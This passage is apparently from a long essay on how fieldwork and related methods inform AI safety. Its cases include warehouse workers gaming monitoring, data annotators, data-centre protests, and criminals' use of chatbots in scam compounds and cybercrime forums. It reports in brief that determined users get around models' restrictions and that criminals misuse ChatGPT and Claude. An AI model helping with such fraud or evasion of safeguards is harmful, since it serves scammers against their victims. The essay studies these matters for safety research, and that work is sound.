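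Reinmund and colleagues combined this fieldwork with 22 earlier studies and five workshops with practitioners, and listed 11 problems that occur when people use such tools in care. Some of their examples could be found without an ethnographer. For example, one hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test while it was introducing a warning system, so the AI received numbers on a different scale. Automatic checks on the incoming data would catch that sooner than a person on the ward would.

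Other examples had nothing to do with the model. At one hospital, doctors rarely saw the medical histories that a computer had generated for them, because overworked nurses had no time to print them. In child welfare, some case workers were concerned about immediate danger to a child, but their tool predicted whether somebody would report the family again over the long term. Even very accurate predictions of this kind may not help a case worker decide what to do that day.

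The list is useful for planning an evaluation, but it doesn't show how common each problem is. It also doesn't independently support the hospital studies, because the 22 papers include those on the Thai clinics, Urbanside and Sepsis Watch. For the falls programme, Reinmund's team interviewed data scientists, managers, consultants and administrators, who may not know how care workers treat the predictions on home visits.

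### Tricks in the warehouse

Workers have more reason to hide a workaround when the AI is monitoring them. Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying Amazon warehouse workers for *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025). Amazon tracks its workers through handheld devices and barcodes on products and staff badges, and uses the data to judge whether they are working fast enough.

Cheon and Erickson found that the labour the system recorded differed from the labour people did, and that someone then had to sort out the discrepancy. A worker who stops to clean up a broken jar, for instance, might scan nothing for ten minutes. Workers also used what they called "tricks" to cope with the system or resist it.

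Cheon and Erickson compare these tricks to the games that Burawoy and his fellow machine operators played in Chicago. The operators competed to beat their quotas, which made a dull job more bearable but also produced more for the company. A trick at Amazon can be a small act of resistance and still help the warehouse run as the managers want, so managers may have good reasons to tolerate some of the tricks they discover.

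The researchers observed workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers, but didn't observe work in the warehouses. Their findings are therefore open to Jerolmack and Khan's objection that people describe their own behaviour inaccurately. The workers who post online may also be angrier or more inventive than the rest. But workers swapping tricks with one another have less reason to mislead than people answering a manager's questionnaire, and Amazon seems unlikely to let outsiders follow its staff for two years.

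Amazon could find the gap between recorded and actual work by comparing its data with video of a sample of shifts. It would have more trouble finding the tricks, because workers who knew about the comparison would avoid using them. Brayne noticed the same reluctance in Los Angeles, where police officers who were happy to collect data on other people resisted having their own cars tracked. A trusted outsider has the greatest advantage over an evaluation in finding this kind of workaround. If a company used such records to train an AI to plan shifts, the AI would learn partly from numbers that workers had arranged to meet a scanner's requirements.

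### Language models in the office and the clinic

In 2023 the software company Atlassian gave a language model to some of the engineers who answer its customers' technical questions. An engineer typed in a question, and the model listed relevant documents and drafted a reply. Rheams's *Ethnographic Perspectives on AI Chatbots in Customer Support* describes a study of 30 participants from March to August that year. Rheams and another researcher recorded about 17 hours of interviews and shadowing by video call, since everyone at the company worked remotely.

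Rheams watched the engineers work before interviewing them, and could then ask about contradictions between what they said and what they did. The team also compared the model's draft with what the engineer had sent in 100 finished cases. Engineers kept the useful parts of a draft and ignored what was irrelevant or wrong. Unlike the breast radiologists, they both used the AI's work and checked it. Engineers with about two years at the company gained the most speed, and those with more experience gained less.

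They had unusually good reasons to be careful, though. The company was recording nearly every click they made with the assistant, the industry had been laying people off, and Rheams was an employee who advised senior management. Rheams told participants that nothing they said would appear in a performance review, and admitted at the start of interviews to worrying about influencing their answers. Even with these sensible precautions, an engineer who feared for his job might have stressed that the AI couldn't work well without him.

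Any company could make the same comparison of drafts and replies without employing an ethnographer. This is also more informative than the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that engineers gave each answer, because a draft with one bad paragraph may still save somebody an hour. According to the interviews, the assistant also made some engineers more confident in their replies. That is good if the replies were right, but a company would want to check how confident the engineers were in the wrong ones.

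The Atlassian study is already old. Its assistant couldn't hold a conversation, and an engineer could check a drafted reply in a few minutes. Today's agents often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and checking all of it may take a supervisor hours. If an employer expects agents to save time and allows none for review, supervisors might end up in a similar position to Urbanside's radiologists, who had three minutes for each patient.

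Angela Aristidou, a researcher at University College London, complained in MIT Technology Review in March 2026 that developers still mostly test whether a model can beat an individual person at an isolated task. Developers can also test how well a model works with its users, and this doesn't require a year of fieldwork in a clinic. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy when researchers tested them alone. They did much worse when volunteers asked them about a medical problem, partly because of how the volunteers wrote their questions. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, which researchers could check by repeating the experiment.

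Tools that write a doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation also need this sort of test. Science News' *Open wide and say AI, + H2O from fog and more* reports that OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper had added racial remarks and medical treatments that nobody mentioned. It also cites a review that found only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient data. The obvious safeguard is for the doctor to read the note before signing it. A hospital could test that by planting a few false sentences in notes from staged consultations. If doctors missed them, a fieldworker could sit in the clinic and see whether they were reading carelessly or were rushed because another patient was waiting.

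## What does fieldwork in neighbourhoods add?

AI also affects people who neither build it nor use it at work. A woman in Dhaka may label pictures for a model she will never see, and a retired couple in Virginia may hear a data centre's fans from their bedroom. Neither is likely to appear in a lab's meetings or usage logs, so a researcher who wants to learn about them has to go where they live.

### The people who label the data

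Language models learn partly from human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give more answers like those they preferred. Companies also pay people to outline objects in pictures, transcribe speech and say whether a text is harmful. Much of this work, called data annotation, takes place in poorer countries. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an older figure, in which Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up half of OpenAI's crowd workers. In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri gave such labour that name because customers rarely notice that people are doing it.

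In *Ghostcrafting AI*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) took up the idea in Bangladesh. They did eight months of fieldwork, in three stretches between May 2024 and August 2025, at six training centres in Dhaka and a charity in Jashore. They interviewed 34 people and sat in on almost 60 hours of classes. Only 15 of the 34 had done annotation, and many designed logos, built websites or did several kinds of work at once. One of them, Abdullah, had rented a desk at a training centre for three years because he had no computer, and he also worked at a fuel station for about $90 a month.

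Low pay gives people a reason to hurry. According to *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), crowd workers spend 18 unpaid minutes on tasks such as looking for jobs for every hour of paid work, so someone who seems to earn $5 an hour actually earns about $3.85. One woman told Rahman and Sultana that transcribing a recording used to take her two to three hours. Now she uploads it privately to YouTube, corrects the grammar in the automatic captions and sends them to the client after 20 or 30 minutes. Her clients may use the transcripts to train speech models, which would then learn partly from YouTube's mistakes, but Rahman and Sultana don't say what the clients do with them.

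The person working may not be the person named on the account. One man used his older brother's identity card because he was under 18. Another worked through a friend's computer in the United States, with the friend's phone number and bank details, and earned far more than he could have with a Bangladeshi profile. Some workers ran small teams under a single account. A lab that bought preference labels from such accounts might count a Bangladeshi as an American, or treat five people's answers as one person's. The study has no evidence that this happened to a lab, though. Most participants used general freelancing sites such as Upwork and Fiverr, and a minority used sites that specialise in data for AI.

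Workers also feared bad ratings. One man said that clients think of four stars as a good review, but that on Fiverr anything below five does real damage. Others said that clients used reviews to punish people who refused extra work. An annotator in this position has good reason to guess what an unclear instruction means instead of questioning it.

Like Szymanski's chatbot developers, who ended up guessing what the experts would say, annotators at two companies in Argentina and Bulgaria were guessing what their clients, the developers, would say. Milagros Miceli and her colleagues did fieldwork at both companies. According to *Whose Ground Truth?*, which summarises their 2020 study, workers assumed that the client knew best and tried to judge ambiguous cases as the client would, often without knowing much about what the client wanted.

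A salaried job doesn't necessarily help. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes two Indian annotation centres where ordinary annotators ranked below quality checkers, assistant team leads and team leads. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), also about India, found that the pursuit of quality led to layers of scrutiny and enormous pressure on workers.

These studies show that annotators defer to clients and sometimes hide how they did the work. It's mostly an inference that the labels are worse as a result, since Rahman and Sultana didn't measure quality or follow any label into a finished model. Quantitative research offers slightly more direct evidence. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compared outside annotators, paid per conversation, with in-house annotators, paid hourly. It argues that paying per conversation encourages quantity and can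 harm quality. An automatic check had flagged ignored instructions in 74% of the outsiders' conversations that in-house staff rejected, but also in 60% of those they accepted, many of them after editing. The two groups differed in more than pay, and the in-house annotators may have preferred their own work.

An experiment can isolate one cause. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 annotators earned a bonus if they got every test question right. Realistic test questions with answers the researchers trusted identified careful annotators better than another kind of question did. Such tests only work when there is a right answer, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data have none, because annotators differ in what they like. An annotator good at guessing what the client liked might pass every check.

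Low pay is unfair even if it doesn't affect the labels. It also becomes a safety matter when the labels train or test a safeguard. For example, Time reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour helping to make ChatGPT less toxic. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes a 2022 paper by Anthropic's researchers, who didn't select raters for agreement and hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". Averaging raters' answers helps only if they make different mistakes. It won't remove the mistakes they share if they are all guessing what the client wants or asking the same WhatsApp group for advice. Labs now also use models to rate answers, so human raters may matter less than they did in 2022, but people still have to check those models.

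### People whom a computer scores

Researchers have spent less time with people subjected to automated policing. Brayne mostly observed it from patrol cars. Alice Goffman lived among people the police were looking for, but Lubet disputed her claim that these people avoided hospitals.

Brayne had tested a broader version of this claim in 2014, using two large national surveys. People who had been stopped by the police, arrested or jailed were less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, employers and schools, all of which keep formal records. They were no less likely to volunteer or go to church. So they seem to have been avoiding records rather than simply withdrawing from other people. The surveys did not cover AI, but they are much better evidence of how common avoidance is than fieldwork in one neighbourhood. Fieldwork is still useful for learning what people think will happen if they go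 to the hospital, and whether they are right.

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks conducted more than a hundred interviews over three years for *Automating Inequality* (2018), her study of welfare. Indiana began automating benefits decisions in 2006, replacing local caseworkers with call centres and online forms. The system treated almost any mistake or missing document as a "failure to cooperate", and its letters often didn't explain what had gone wrong. Omega Young missed a phone appointment because she was in hospital with cancer. She lost her health insurance as a result, and won her appeal the day after she died.

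If someone gave up instead of appealing, Indiana's records would show that the person hadn't cooperated and wouldn't show an error. An agency that judged its system by the number of successful appeals would therefore undercount its errors. Researchers can find such people through interviews, but checking a sample of old decisions is a better way to count them. After Michigan's unemployment agency automated its fraud accusations, the state reviewed more than 22,000 of them and found that 93% were wrong.

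Indiana's system followed rules and didn't learn from data. Eubanks also visited Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a statistical model scored calls to a child-abuse hotline. The model drew on records of public services, so it had more information about a mother who used a county clinic than about a richer mother with a private therapist. Parents resented this, and Eubanks warned that families might start avoiding services that could help them. The county could test that prediction by checking whether fewer people used its voluntary services after it introduced the model.

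Evidence about street cameras and sensors is weaker. The Our Data Bodies project, which included Eubanks, interviewed residents of Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles about the data that agencies and companies collected on them. But interviews can't show whether anyone took a different route home to avoid a camera.

These findings mostly concern fairness, since the errors fall on the people least able to cope with them. They also matter for the right to complain, a common safeguard. An AI company could make the same mistake as a welfare office if it takes a low number of complaints as a sign of safety.

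### What polls leave out about data centres

About 70% of Americans told Gallup that they opposed building an AI data centre in their community, according to PBS. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, Political Wire reported. It is less clear what they were voting against. In Janesville, Wisconsin, residents got the council to put a measure on the ballot that would require a citywide vote on any development worth $450 million or more, according to the Badger Institute's *Plethora of polls show ‘emotional response to arguments,’ says Port mayor*. A resident who wanted the data centre but also wanted a say could reasonably have voted yes.

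Researchers can ask for reasons in a survey, but the answers depend on who asks and how. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 39% of Americans said that data centres harm the environment and 4% said they help it. It also cites a survey by Airedale by Modine, which makes cooling equipment for data centres. In that survey, 45% expected data centres to have a positive effect on their community and 19% expected a negative one.

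Jasmine Sun, the writer who interviewed lab researchers in San Francisco, spent about ten days in Wisconsin and Michigan during the 2026 primaries. The data center protests baffled her friends in the AI industry, who thought people might have watched too many TikToks about water. She told Silver (2026), in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, that residents were often angriest with their own local officials, who they thought had sold out to a big corporation. She heard very little about AI unless she brought it up.

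Much of this anger was about secrecy. Developers commonly asked officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, partly to stop towns comparing offers and farmers raising the price of their land. Eric Bonds, a sociologist in Virginia, found such agreements in at least 25 of 31 projects, as reported in Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, WPR reports, the city's development corporation signed one with an unknown shell company called Balloonist, and the project turned out to be Meta's. Bonds could count the agreements without visiting the towns, but Sun learned from officials that rumours then spread on Facebook and that councillors who had signed couldn't correct them.

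This could change what a company does. A company that relied on polls might offer better cooling and more tax revenue. But in Sun's essay *No data centers in my backyard*, residents answer one such promise after another with "I don't believe them", and bigger sums sometimes make them suspect a bribe.

The researcher Andy Masley reads the evidence differently. TechSpot reports that he reviewed the polls and concluded that people were mainly reacting to local environmental and economic harms, not to distrust of Big Tech or AI. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a resident who fears a higher electricity bill has more reason to worry if she thinks the company is lying about it. Sun chose places where a fight was already under way, and activists are easy to find there. A spokesman for the data-centre industry told the Badger Institute that anyone who talks to a vocal protester will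 have "a very misinformed conversation". But Sun also talked to planners, an electrical contractor and a union leader, who were delighted with the work.

Her explanation may also apply to only a small share of opponents. Fortune (2026) cites a report that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. The rest may never have heard of Balloonist. In Milwaukee Magazine's *Sparks Fly As Big Data Centers Come to Small-Town Wisconsin*, Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, suggests that a zoning board gives ordinary people a rare chance to push back against the AI industry. If he is right, some of the protest is about AI even when the protesters don't mention it.

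Local reporters have explained why official decisions are also a poor guide to what a town wants. *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Saline Township rejected a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, the township settled, and construction began weeks after the vote. Spotlight PA (2026) explains that every town in Pennsylvania must set aside land even for industries it dislikes. A council there might create a zone for data centres only to have some control over where they go.

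Ten days is also very short for fieldwork. *Repertoires of Contention* (2026) reports longer work, begun in 2021, with people living near a gas-fired bitcoin mine on Seneca Lake in New York. The researchers did participant observation and 19 interviews, but they also built tools for the mine's opponents, so its supporters may not have confided in them. Researchers from the Data & Society institute have been travelling through Pennsylvania's data-centre towns and promise a full report in late 2026 in *The Hidden Costs of AI*.

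Residents made the most safety-relevant discovery. People at Great Oak, a housing estate beside Amazon data centres in Virginia, complained of a constant hum and documented tones near 140 hertz. Noise limits usually use dB(A), a decibel scale that gives little weight to low frequencies, which pass through walls most easily. A data centre can therefore meet the limit and still keep people awake. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) reports that the county has moved towards measures that capture low frequencies.

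They also warn that most readings come from uncalibrated meters, and they found no peer-reviewed measurements at any large American site. Amateur readings can be too high or too low. *The Cloud Next Door* (2025) reports phone-app readings of 28 decibels at 200 feet from a data centre and 22 decibels two miles away. Both are quieter than most bedrooms, so either the app was wrong or the site wasn't loud. An engineer with a calibrated meter could settle the matter fairly quickly, but only if someone takes the complaint seriously enough to send one.

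The hum of data centres is a health concern, higher bills are mostly a fairness concern, and secret deals are a political one. The politics could still affect estimates of catastrophic risk, because labs need data centres to train stronger models. Fortune reports that opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. People in the industry told Sun that the opposition was only an annoyance, since many sites are already under construction and companies can also build abroad. Whether they are right matters for forecasts of AI progress, and depends partly on how long the protesters keep going.

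### Should all of this count as safety?

Some people think "safety" should cover far less than this. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. The argument for a narrow meaning is practical: if low wages, electricity bills and models that deceive their developers are all safety problems, a company can fix whichever is cheapest and say it has become safer. The problems also need different experts, since someone who can detect deception in a model probably has no expertise in zoning.

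A broad meaning can also hurt the people it is supposed to help. The residents of Saline Township had a complaint about democracy, and they shouldn't have to show that anyone was in danger to be heard.

On the other side, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in Science in 2023 that technical work alone can't make AI safe, because the harm a system does depends on the people and institutions around it. For example, a lab that treated the Dhaka study as purely about labour rights would have no reason to ask whether the raters behind its harmfulness filter were sharing accounts. It also matters who chooses the definition, because researchers at a lab are more likely to worry about a rogue model than about a hum they can't hear.

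Lazar and Nelson are right about where to look for causes, but we can accept that without calling everything safety. Naming the risk each time is clearer. Asking whether a finding would change a risk estimate doesn't settle what counts as safety, because lost sleep is also a risk. A lab shouldn't count a pay rise for annotators as safety work unless it has checked that their labels improved, though it may well owe them the rise anyway.

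## Can fieldwork reveal how AI is misused?

The annotators in Dhaka who shared accounts risked losing work if a client found out. People who use AI for fraud or sexual abuse risk prison, so they have much stronger reasons to avoid researchers. Even so, earlier fieldworkers learned a great deal from offenders, mostly by spending years around them.

### Crack sellers and their wages

In the 1980s the anthropologist Philippe Bourgois moved to East Harlem, in New York, to study its whole untaxed economy, from kerbside car repairs to illegal betting. In his book *In Search of Respect*, he recalls that he had never heard of crack when he arrived. By the end of the year, most of his friends and neighbours there were selling it, smoking it or worrying about it. If he had written a questionnaire before he moved in, he wouldn't have asked about crack.

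Bourgois stayed for three and a half years, much of it on the street, in crackhouses and in people's homes, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *In Search of Respect*. He found that street dealers worked gruelling shifts for roughly the minimum wage. Some relied on food stamps and hid them out of shame, Times Higher Education reports. He thought many of them wanted respect as well as money.

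The sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh obtained a Chicago gang's accounts after years of fieldwork, and analysed them in 2000 with the economist Steven Levitt. On average, members earned slightly more than they could have in legal jobs, but most of the money went to a few people at the top. Levitt and Venkatesh concluded that ordinary members stayed mainly because they hoped to become rich later. Arrest figures can't show any of this. The finding about wages doesn't hold everywhere, though, since people involved in drug dealing in Managua earned far more than the local median.

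A fieldworker studying AI misuse could ask who does it, what they earn from it and why they do it. The answers could show which safeguards would stop these people.

### What former workers say about scam compounds

The United Nations estimates that hundreds of thousands of workers from more than 50 countries are trapped in South-East Asia's scam centres, Fortune (2025) reports. Many have to befriend strangers online over weeks or months so that their bosses can sell them fake investments. The researcher Ling Li recalls in Global China Pulse's *Doing Fieldwork at the Margins* that when she arrived in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, in 2022, she felt that nobody would tell her the truth.

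Li and her colleagues learned much of what they know from people who had got out of the compounds. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which Li co-wrote, draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 had done low-level work, most as trafficking victims, and 30 were more senior, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. Some trafficking victims drew floor plans. The researchers also made undercover contact on the messaging service Telegram to help locate compounds, but their account of the work inside comes from interviews.

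The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said that ChatGPT was part of the daily work. Workers used it mainly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. The researchers found the 34 through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and some may have come from the same compounds, so they can't be treated as a random sample. The same result from a random sample would imply that at least 92% of such workers used ChatGPT.

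Nobody reported an AI running a whole scam. Insiders said that senior staff always took over to collect the money, and that the main obstacle to automating the rest was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. Testing the model could show that it can hold these conversations, but not that forced labour was cheaper. The price difference matters for safety because it could disappear if models get cheaper. Gressel and colleagues also expect police pressure on the compounds to encourage automation by making it harder to rely on captive workers.

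They estimate that 87% of scam labour consists of scripted conversation that a model could take over. The figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so it may be quite different elsewhere. They also didn't measure whether the compounds that used ChatGPT took more money from victims. A manager might insist on using ChatGPT just because a rival compound does.

It is difficult to return to a scam compound to check earlier findings, because the compound may be gone within three months. In January 2026 the Cambodian government announced a crackdown, and *Southeast Asia's whack-a-mole scam economy* (Franceschini, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes how many operations closed temporarily, released their staff or moved them elsewhere. Burawoy, by contrast, could compare his Chicago factory with Donald Roy's account of it from 30 years before.

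### Fraudsters in West Africa

Carlos Barragán, a Spanish journalist, got closer to direct observation. The World (2026) reports that he spent time in Lagos with some of Nigeria's romance scammers, known as Yahoo Boys, for a book about them. The scammers sit in cafés and hotel rooms there and chat with foreigners on their phones.

Academic researchers have mostly used interviews. *Factors influencing involvement in cyber-frauds in west Africa* draws on 36 interviews with active fraudsters, officials and charity workers, and argues that some communities in Ghana and Nigeria now treat fraud as a normal vocation. *Fraud as legitimate retribution for colonial injustice*, whose title gives one of the justifications for fraud, is based on interviews with romance fraudsters and police officers. For *Conversations with deviant website developers*, Whittaker, McGuire and Lazarus (2025) interviewed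 14 Cameroonians who build websites for fake online shops. The developers talked about civil war, power cuts and internet blackouts.

These studies aren't about AI, but they help in judging how much difference it could make. A better model is no use to a developer without electricity. Soares, Lazarus and Button (2025), in *Love, lies, and larceny*, examined the case files of 100 convicted Nigerian offenders and found that most were men aged 18 to 28 who were at university or had graduated. Such men may need less help with English than a trafficked worker does who has to write in a language he can't speak. (Offenders whom the police never caught may be different, of course.)

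### Reading the cybercrime forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied cybercriminals only through their writing. They searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels and found 97,895 relevant discussions from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these. One of them also read more than 20,000 others and spent around five hours reading the forums' own pages, to add what the paper calls an "immersive ethnographic component".

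Five hours is very little immersion next to Bourgois's three and a half years, and the researchers didn't ask anyone questions. But reading on this scale does teach someone the forums' conventions. Forum members talked excitedly about chatbots that sellers advertised as made for crime, and someone counting keywords could have mistaken this for widespread use. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the talk was mostly a shared pastime. They found much speculation and many requests for free access, but no significant evidence that beginners had done anything useful with these chatbots. People who said they had developed one admitted that it offered nothing new.

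They found that AI had done little to help unskilled people become capable hackers. Beginners could already get ready-made tools, and experienced members mocked those who tried to write their own with AI. Skilled members did save time on ordinary programming, often in their legal jobs. AI was more useful for low-profit schemes that were already largely automated, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money. Romance scammers used it too, but some complained that they were losing victims to chatbots, because lonely people could now talk to an AI directly.

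The researchers took another sample up to 10 July 2026. By then many forum members were using Anthropic's Claude for routine programming, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get good results. Members often announced that they had finished a piece of software with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

This conclusion relies partly on an absence of evidence. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had made hacking much easier, somebody would be selling guides and services based on it, as forum members did with earlier methods. The argument is fairly good for open forums, where sellers want customers, but weaker for people who have found something profitable and don't want competitors. One forum member remarked that the few who succeed would never want to draw attention to their work. The researchers also accept that they can't see into closed groups, and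 models have improved since July.

*Unintentional Consequences* (2025) seems to disagree with them. It compared cybercrime-related activity before and after AI models became publicly available and found an increase, though it warns against assuming that the models caused it. Both findings could be true if AI has increased spam and fraud without creating many new hackers.

Hughes and colleagues also had an AI model select and label discussions. About 80% of those it selected were relevant, but it put almost all of them in the wrong category. The selected discussions were also overwhelmingly about programming with AI, which would have made this topic look far more common than it was. The researchers noticed because they had also read random samples.

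### Communities that make sexual deepfakes

Research on people who make sexual images of others without their consent also relies heavily on posts. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments on the message board 4chan and 78,308 Reddit submissions, all from 165 days in 2025. They describe communities whose members exchange resources, advice and finished images across several platforms, so the activity isn't all visible from any one platform.

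*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 public models for imitating particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads. Of more than 2,000 it examined closely, 96% targeted women. Some targets were celebrities and others were Instagram users with few followers. According to the paper, these figures are probably only a fraction of the total, because many people keep their models private.

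Counts like these show the size of the problem better than fieldwork could, but they reveal little about why people do it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) summarises earlier research on motives, which include money, curiosity, power, revenge and wanting to silence the victim. The right safeguard depends on the motive. Cutting off payments might stop someone who sells images, but it won't stop a man who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend. Posts are weak evidence of motive, because members may be showing off to one another. A fieldworker would want to see whom members admired and what newcomers had to do to be accepted.

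Posts can still help test a safeguard. Hughes and colleagues found a seller in 2023 who charged $1 per image, and they suggest tracking such prices. People who pay for the images presumably find it hard to make them themselves, so a falling price could mean that safeguards are weakening. It could also mean that more sellers are competing.

### What AI companies can see

AI companies publish reports on misuse of their products. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had disrupted a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, by banning accounts and blocking new registrations. The criminals had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

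Unlike an interviewer, a company knows exactly what someone typed, can search all of its accounts for similar requests, and can ban the person the same day. But it can't easily tell whether the person typing was a gangster or a captive with a quota, or whether the victim ever paid. It may not know which country the person is in, since 30 of the 34 insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues said workers hid their location. A request to translate a friendly message also looks much the same whoever sends it.

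A single company also does not see the other tools involved. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the television programme Frontline, found that technology from American companies plays a key role in the scam industry. A former worker could describe which products a scam compound used together. They could also describe what happened after a ban, which would have achieved very little if everyone had a new account within hours.

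Hughes and colleagues distrust reports from security firms, which have a commercial reason to make a few experiments sound like a major threat. They point out that AI companies also generally keep the data behind their reports private. An AI company's incentives are more mixed, because a misuse report shows that the company is vigilant but also that criminals find its product useful.

Researchers can also learn about misuse from its victims. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) is based on interviews with merchants and platform workers about customers who demand refunds using fake evidence, such as AI-generated pictures. The interviewees can describe the fakes they noticed or suspected, but they can't say how many fooled them.

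### Has anyone had to change an estimate?

The forum research is the best evidence so far that people overestimated how much AI helps beginners to hack. It supports lowering that estimate for open forums up to July 2026, though the researchers read posts rather than living among hackers. Hughes and colleagues also found that the models' built-in restrictions made misuse slower and more expensive, even though determined people could get around them. Companies considering dropping such restrictions because they are imperfect should weigh this finding.

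In fraud, by contrast, everyone Gressel and colleagues asked described AI as part of the daily routine, though someone who read only about occasional bans might think it played a minor role. They found that fraud was not yet fully automated, for a reason unrelated to the models' abilities. Neither study establishes how much extra money AI brings in. Offenders' own estimates probably wouldn't settle it, since the programmers METR studied were so wrong about their own speed.

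### Courts, lies and danger

In most countries, researchers can't refuse to tell a court what people said to them in confidence, as lawyers usually can. In 1993 an American court jailed Rik Scarce, a sociology student who studied radical environmentalists, for 159 days because he wouldn't answer a grand jury's questions about confidential conversations. American health agencies can issue certificates that let researchers refuse such demands, but these don't cover every project or bind foreign courts. Alice Goffman destroyed her field notes to avoid the risk of being forced to disclose them.

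Some laws also require people to report what they know without being asked. In Britain, for example, it can be a crime to withhold information that might help prevent a terrorist attack. A researcher should therefore tell informants at the start what she would have to report, and they may then avoid the subjects that matter most for safety. Yates, who spent 20 months studying youth and crime in a working-class community, describes similar dilemmas over evidence of crimes and the protection of children. These dilemmas would be worse in a deepfake community, because a researcher who saved a sexual image of a child might be committing a crime herself.

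Researchers can sometimes get round the problem of access by deceiving people. For *Anansi* (2026), researchers posed as victims to study job scammers, with their ethics board's approval. They argued that the scammers faced no more risk than usual and would have behaved differently if they had known they were being studied. This seems defensible when a researcher briefly exchanges messages with a stranger who is trying to steal from them. Joining a group for a year under a false name is harder to defend, because the researcher would befriend people under false pretences and might have to help with a crime to be accepted.

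Hughes and colleagues didn't ask forum members for consent, which would have been impractical with so many anonymous people. They didn't name the forums, and they altered every quotation so that nobody could trace it. Other academics can still apply to use the archive. The researchers considered retaliation against them unlikely but possible, and they arranged psychological support because the material could be distressing. The danger is greater for people who have worked in a compound, where managers use violence. Gressel and colleagues made no recordings and interviewed only people they had confirmed were physically safe.

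### People with no group to join

The misuse that worries AI companies most is someone using a model to help make a weapon capable of killing many people. Participant observation is almost useless for finding such a person if he works alone, because it depends on watching people deal with one another, as Whyte watched the Nortons. A lone attacker has no meetings to attend, no newcomers to teach and no informant who can explain him.

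He would also be extremely rare. Suppose one in 100,000 members of some online community wanted to build such a weapon. A fieldworker would have to get to know about 300,000 members to have a 95% chance of meeting even one, and he would have good reason to lie to her. Some lone attackers tell somebody beforehand, so she might hear a rumour, but then she should call the police instead of waiting to see what happens.

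A government's secret weapons programme has a community, but outsiders can't join it. Gusterson had to rely on interviews at Livermore, even though everyone knew the laboratory existed and what it made. The forum research doesn't cover state-backed hackers. Company reports are more useful here. Hughes and colleagues describe one in which Anthropic said that cyber-espionage groups had used its coding assistant to run existing tools on a larger scale. Critics replied that many of these attempts seem to have failed, but no fieldworker could have observed them.

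Terrorist groups are a partial exception. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had thousands of members, and researchers led by Richard Danzig later interviewed some of them in prison. The interviews could explain how the cult carried out its attack, but, like Vaughan's work on Challenger, they came only after people had died. An AI company has a better chance of noticing a lone weapon-maker in time than a fieldworker does, because it can search its records for suspicious requests, but it will find nothing if he runs a model on his own computer.

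## Can usage logs, AI interviewers and field trials do the same job?

The usage logs in which a company might find a lone weapon-maker also show what millions of ordinary people do with its model. Fieldworkers argue for observation because people describe their own behaviour badly, but logs also record behaviour directly, without an observer in the room. AI can interview more people in a week than an ethnographer could in her career, and a randomised trial can show what a tool causes, which a year of observation can't. If these methods find everything that matters, there is little reason to pay for fieldwork.

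### How a model reads the logs

Anthropic can't simply have its staff read what people write to Claude. The conversations are private, and there are far too many of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that has Claude read the conversations and shows analysts only summaries of large groups. It works roughly like this:

1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the person wanted done, and leaves out anything that could identify someone.
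2. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups (clusters).
3. The system discards any group that comes from too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample from each remaining group and gives the group a title and a summary.
5. Claude then checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
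6. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered their categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

Fieldworkers claim to discover things that nobody thought to ask about. Clio can do some of this too, because analysts can browse the groups without knowing what they are looking for. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to fool search engines, which a fieldworker couldn't have found because there was nobody to observe.

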